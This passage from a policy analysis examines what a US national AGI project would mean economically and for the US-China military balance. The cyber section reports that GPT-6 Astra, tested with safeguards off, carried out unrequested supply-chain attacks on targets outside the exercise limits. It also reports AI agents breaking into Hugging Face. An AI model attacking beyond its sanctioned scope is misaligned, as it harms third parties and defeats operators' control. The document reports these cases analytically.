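GATE can't estimate this cost because it assumes a single planner puts AI to the best use for everyone. It doesn't include companies or agencies that might hold a model back.

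Releasing the model would have a drawback too, since Chinese developers could train on its answers. If such copying would halve the lead, withholding the model would cost the economy more than releasing it once the delay exceeded half the original lead (own arithmetic). With a ten-month lead, that limit would be five months. It would be shorter if China could also steal the model while the project was keeping it from American companies.

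The government could get some of the benefit without releasing the model by having it search for new drugs or materials and licensing the discoveries to companies. Those inventions would be valuable, but most of the gains in GATE and in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation come from AI doing ordinary work throughout the economy, which licensing a few discoveries wouldn't provide.

Exports would suffer as well. The Trump administration wants other countries to build on American chips and models, but a classified model would leave foreign customers with older American products or newer Chinese ones. The project's advantage in computing power probably matters more than its head start, and without revenue from sales that advantage would shrink unless Congress replaced the money.

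A government-run project that sold access would avoid most of these losses. But a single seller usually charges more than competing sellers do, and high prices slow adoption. Congress could set a low price, or let private companies sell the model, as Forethought suggested.

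## What a lead would do to the military balance

A lead of several months in AI could give the United States a temporary advantage over China in cyber operations. It would matter less for weapons that take years to build. It is very unlikely to let either country disarm the other, because some nuclear weapons would probably survive any attack.

Some supporters of a national project expect far more. Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". A country with such an advantage could disable a rival's forces before the rival caught up. Katzke and Futerman argue that a sudden leap in capability wouldn't be enough to do this, because AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence.

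### From a better model to a usable weapon

Four things have to happen before a lead in AI affects a war. A model has to become capable of something new, engineers have to turn that capability into a weapon or a plan of attack, the armed forces have to get enough of it and train with it, and leaders have to decide to use it. The table shows how long the second and third steps took in some American programmes.

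| Programme | From start to first working version | From then to service or first use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb (1942–1945) | 3 years | 3 weeks | 3 years |
| Polaris submarine missile (1956–1960) | 3.5 years | 4 months | 4 years |
| F-117 stealth aircraft (1978–1983) | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| F-35 fighter (2001–2015) | 5 years | 8.5 years | 14 years |

Years can pass between a weapon entering service and the decision to use it. The F-117 entered service in 1983 and flew its first combat mission in 1989. Software can be put to use much faster. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video, and had its first programs working in the Middle East by the end of that year.

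The political scientist James Fearon expects similar delays with AGI, because physics, engineering, production and training all come between an idea and its use. He makes the argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

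Delays don't cancel a lead by themselves, because the rival has to go through the same steps. The lead that matters in a war is:

lead in fielded weapons = lead in AI + rival's time from model to weapon − leader's time from model to weapon

Suppose pooling gives the United States an 11-month lead in AI. If both countries need four years to field a new weapon, the United States gets it 11 months earlier. If China needs only three, it gets the weapon a month before the United States (own arithmetic). That one-year difference is small compared with the differences in the table, so a country's speed in building and adopting weapons could easily matter more than its lead in AI.

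The leader also has to make enough weapons, and use them, before the rival catches up. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it had just 13 at the end of 1947, and its monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin the following June.

### Cyber operations

AI models can be put to use faster in cyber operations than in other military areas, and the evidence of what they can do is strongest there. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability. Under the company's 2025 framework, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI had first treated a model as "High", one level lower, in February. The public version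 of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities.

The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra on simulated networks, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a victim through software or a supplier it trusts. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). Nobody had asked for these attacks, and the targets were outside the limits of the exercise. The result is evidence of the model's skill, but also of a serious problem for commanders, who need weapons that attack only the targets they choose.

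AI agents have also broken into a real company, Hugging Face. METR's August report on the attack found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. No public evidence yet shows AI disabling a defended military network and keeping it disabled during a war.

Damaging military equipment is harder than getting into a network. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reportedly took several years to prepare, because its makers had to learn how those particular machines worked. Iran replaced about 1,000 damaged centrifuges and went on enriching uranium. A better AI model could shorten the preparation, but it would still need details about the equipment that aren't on the internet.

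A lead of months would matter here. Chinese developers would reach Astra's September level in about March 2027 if they are six months behind, or in August if they are 11 months behind (own arithmetic). The United States could use that time to repair its own systems, and to break into foreign networks and leave hidden ways back in. Some of that access would outlast the lead, because organisations are slow to fix even known flaws. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack two months before it began in May 2017, but another attack, NotPetya, still spread through the same flaw in June.

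Fearon thinks a country could greatly strengthen a conventional attack, at least briefly, if it could remove every intruder from its own systems while disabling the enemy's communications and targeting. He doesn't know whether this is realistic, or whether the enemy would notice the preparations. If both countries had similar abilities, neither could be sure its own systems would work, which might make both more reluctant to start a war.

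### Intelligence and planning

AI already reduces the number of people armed forces need to choose targets. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) reports that a US Army corps using Maven software needed about 20 people to match the output of a targeting cell that had about 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In February 2024, US Central Command said it had used Maven's tools to help find targets for air strikes in the Middle East.

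A better model would probably analyze more intercepted messages and satellite images, and do so more accurately. In a war already under way, a few months' lead could therefore help a country find targets faster, though this would be useful only if it had enough missiles to hit them.

Whether AI can predict what an enemy will do is much less certain. Sarah Kreps thinks AGI could simulate crises and warn leaders how a rival would interpret their actions. Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether such forecasts were any good, because wars between great powers are too rare and too varied to provide much of a test. A general can also choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, and no amount of intelligence would let the enemy predict the result before the order went out.

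### Drones and autonomous weapons

Better AI could let drones find targets without a human pilot, keep working when the enemy jams their radio links, and coordinate in large groups. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026) examines how this would affect the balance between quality and quantity. In one of its examples, described in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, 300 excellent autonomous jets lose to 950 cheaper drones, even though each jet can destroy nine enemy aircraft for every one lost.

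The result comes from a model that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. If every aircraft can shoot at every enemy, a force's strength is the quality of each aircraft multiplied by the square of their number. The jets score 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones score 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. But if the aircraft fight one-on-one, strength is quality multiplied by number, and the jets win easily with 2,700 against 950 (own arithmetic).

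The same formulas can show the value of a lead in software. If a better model doubled the effectiveness of each American drone, China would need 41 percent more drones to cancel the advantage under the first formula, and twice as many under the second (own arithmetic). China makes most of the world's small civilian drones, so it might be able to build enough in either case. American drone numbers have been disappointing. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, announced in August 2023, was meant to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. Ukraine, which was fighting for survival, made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, according to its government.

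China has also moved quickly with underwater drones. In his USCC testimony, *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) described two Chinese designs, each about 40 metres long, and said the United States had nothing comparable under way. He thinks China could field new undersea systems first because it has more industrial capacity and is more willing to deploy imperfect systems. Either advantage would shorten China's time from model to weapon in the formula above.

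A short lead in AI would matter little unless the United States had already built the drones, in which case it could send them better software within weeks. Fearon guesses that such weapons would favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves by crossing open ground. He also notes that Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, so being first can decide a war against a weaker opponent that has no nuclear weapons.

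### Submarines, mobile missiles and missile defence

The claim that a lead would be militarily decisive depends most on the ability to find hidden nuclear weapons and shoot down those in flight, but the evidence is weakest for these abilities. An attacker would have to simultaneously locate every submarine hidden at sea and every truck moving missiles from place to place.

China is trying to build a network that tracks American submarines, with sensors on the seabed, in buoys, on ships and aircraft, and in space. AI would combine their signals in a system that Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain". Brookes (2026), a rear admiral in US naval intelligence, told the USCC that the network was meant to erode American advantages under water. Horowitz says that much of it is still research and prototypes, and that AI is unlikely to make the ocean transparent because communication under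 water is so difficult. In New Kerala's *US Navy Warns China Closing Undersea Gap, Threatening Pacific Edge*, two Navy officers similarly worry that American submarines will have less room to hide in important areas, not that they will become visible everywhere.

Horowitz says that the Chinese navy's own documents describe its crewed submarines as highly vulnerable to American surveillance. An American lead in AI might make them even more vulnerable, but Beijing could rely more on land-based missiles.

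Missile defence has a poor record even against simple attacks. The main American homeland defence system had hit its target in 12 of 21 tests by the end of 2023, even though the crews knew about the tests in advance. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but the system has fewer than 50 interceptors, and each one still has to reach the warhead. New interceptors, radars and satellites would take years to build, so a lead of a few months would make almost no difference to missile defence.

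### Why a surviving nuclear force limits what a lead can do

Before nuclear weapons, a country had to defeat an enemy's army to destroy the cities behind it. A country with nuclear missiles can destroy its attacker's cities even while losing on the battlefield, provided that some of its missiles survive. Planners call this ability a secure second strike.

Fearon argues that even if AGI made the American economy and armed forces far stronger than China's, the United States couldn't safely invade China. His example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, a tiny economy, and thousands fewer nuclear warheads than the United States. Yet invading North Korea would be extremely dangerous, and American pressure hasn't made its government give up its nuclear weapons.

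A country would need a nearly perfect first strike or a nearly perfect defence to escape this limit. Suppose an attacker has the same chance of destroying each enemy missile launcher, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others (own arithmetic).

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of the 100 survives | Average survivors out of 400 | Chance that none of the 400 survives |
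|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 20 | Almost zero |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 4 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 0.4 | 67% |

China had about 600 warheads and 350 new missile silos, according to the USCC's 2025 report as cited in Fox News' *Sen. Hagerty highlights 'serious threats' AI poses as US, China competition escalates*, so the right-hand columns are closer to its position. Defences would help the attacker, but not enough to protect its cities reliably. If five missiles with one warhead each survived, and defences had an 80 percent chance of stopping each one, the attacker would still have a 67 percent chance of losing at least one city (own arithmetic).

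A cyberattack on the enemy's command system is the main exception to the assumption of independence, because it could stop many launchers at once. Fearon thinks governments can prevent this by keeping those systems off outside networks and by using printed tables of random codes. The effects of an attack on communications would also be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the missiles before the enemy restored contact. Nobody could rehearse such an operation on the real system, and AGI couldn't calculate reliable odds for a plan with thousands of untested steps.

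The defender can also add decoys, move launchers more often, or build weapons that avoid missile defences, such as Russia's Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. It could put missile submarines in a large inland lake, or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country in advance. Most of these measures take time, so a sudden leap in AI would be more dangerous than steady progress. But China already has hundreds of launchers, and it wouldn't need AGI to build decoys.

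Fearon also cites RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining signals from enough sensors to find every weapon may be a problem that no computer can solve in a reasonable time. Such results usually apply to exact answers in the hardest cases, so they don't rule out a good approximation, but a disarming strike needs something very close to an exact answer.

A superintelligence might still find a method nobody has thought of. Fearon argues that if we allow it any power consistent with physics, we can invent threats without limit and have no basis for making policy. His argument doesn't rule out the danger, but it puts the burden on those who claim a decisive advantage to name the method and explain why the defender couldn't counter it.

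Nuclear weapons don't prevent every use of a lead in AI. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side shows how much risk of nuclear war it will accept. A threat of nuclear war is believable when a government's survival is at stake, but much less so in response to a cyberattack or the loss of a small island. An American lead could therefore matter in conflicts where nuclear threats are less believable, and Taiwan is the most important case. If better targeting helped one side destroy the other's ships and air bases in the first days, that side might win before either government was willing to risk its cities. But Beijing cares intensely about Taiwan, so the risk of nuclear escalation would be high.

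### Fear of losing deterrence

A government might act on the fear that its nuclear weapons will soon be useless, even if that fear is mistaken. From 1981 the KGB ran a programme called RYaN to look for signs of an American nuclear first strike. It used a computer model that compared Soviet and American strength, and the model's falling estimates of Soviet strength added to the alarm in Moscow. In November 1983, Soviet forces put some nuclear-capable aircraft on alert during a NATO exercise, although the United States had no plan for a surprise attack.

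Another contributor to the collection, Karl Mueller, argues that what leaders believe about AGI will matter more for stability than what it can do. He doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks armed forces would then need more than a few years to integrate it. But starting a national project would signal that Washington expected AGI to have enormous effects much sooner. China could respond by sabotaging the project. It could also build more warheads, keep missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, or let junior commanders fire them if they lost contact with Beijing. Each of these nuclear measures would make China's deterrent harder to defeat, but also make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

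Fearon thinks a planned first strike would remain unlikely, because leaders would see little to gain from such a gamble. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. In such a crisis, a small improvement in the ability to find missiles could be dangerous, even if it fell far short of what a disarming strike requires.

The contributors disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Kreps believes the dangerous time is the long period when nobody knows how close rivals are to AGI, so a quick and visible arrival would be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed leads developers to neglect safety and makes crises more likely. Kreps's argument depends on governments being able to observe each other's progress. It gives little support to the secret national project that supporters want, because secrecy would remove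 much of that transparency.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States not to rely on winning the race, but to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against whatever AI-enabled weapons a rival develops, so that it could cope whoever reached AGI first. This would be useful under almost any forecast, but it would cost money and wouldn't bring AGI forward. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that a group of leading states and companies make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by using separate hardware. That might reduce false alarms, but the two would be much harder to separate if a national project trained one model for both purposes.

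### How quickly the two armed forces adopt AI

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) thinks AI is unlikely to fundamentally reshape military affairs. It looks for four signs of a military revolution: new technology, new weapons systems, new ways of fighting, and changes in how armed forces are organised. A better model provides only the new technology. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* also treats adoption as more important than having the best model, but concludes that the country whose armed forces adopt AI fastest will have the advantage.

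Armed forces could adopt AGI faster than the argument from slow adoption suggests, because war speeds up adoption, as it did in Ukraine, and AGI could do some of the work of adoption itself, as it could in business. Both reasons apply best to cyber operations and intelligence. Armed forces would still have to build weapons, test them safely and persuade officers to trust them. Heitzenrater and colleagues also expect them to need different habits, such as giving junior commanders more freedom to act, which better software doesn't create.

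China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), aim to match or surpass the American military by the middle of the century. In *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from Chinese military journals and newspapers. The articles' writers mostly want AI to speed up the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to destroying it, and to improve supply and maintenance. They also admit that data is scarce, algorithms are inadequate and officers don't understand AI. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of loss of control over AI or of the risk that it could escalate a conflict, which is a worrying sign for how careful the PLA would be in a crisis. But the articles may not reflect what the PLA does.

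The USCC's 2026 report has chapters on undersea competition, China's military and commercial use of data, and China's AI industry. According to UA.News' *US Commission* (2026), which relays a CNBC account, the report says that the PLA is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips for military AI. Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* says that the report also describes cyber operations against American infrastructure and influence campaigns that use AI. The report also finds that the PLA has made steady progress towards being ready to invade Taiwan in 2027, despite large purges of its officers.

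These accounts give more evidence of China's intentions than of how well its systems work. The Pentagon's December 2025 report found that China was catching up in generative AI, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). But according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*, the same report describes China as still developing the ideas and capabilities it would need for AI-driven warfare. The 2027 date matters most for a national project, because if a war over Taiwan began that year, a project that started in January would have had little or no time to produce anything its country's armed forces could use.

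### Whether a government project would speed up military use

The Manhattan Project went from its first test to its first use in three weeks because the Army had prepared to deliver the bomb in advance. The Army began modifying bombers in 1943 and formed a special unit to fly them in December 1944, seven months before anyone knew the bomb would work. A national AI project could also shorten the delay between development and military use by giving military engineers early access to models, clearing researchers to use secret data, and preparing secure computers before training finished.

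A national project would also remove the risk that a company refuses military work. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, although other companies took over. However, the Pentagon can get much of the same benefit through contracts. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each.

The benefit would depend on the kind of operation. If early preparation saved three months, a cyber unit that would otherwise have needed six months could start in half the time, but a weapon that would have taken four years would arrive only 6 percent sooner (own arithmetic). Owning the laboratory wouldn't help the government build drones or train crews faster, and those steps take most of the time. It could make some preparation harder, since strict secrecy would keep the model from many of the officers and weapons makers who would have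 to learn to use it.
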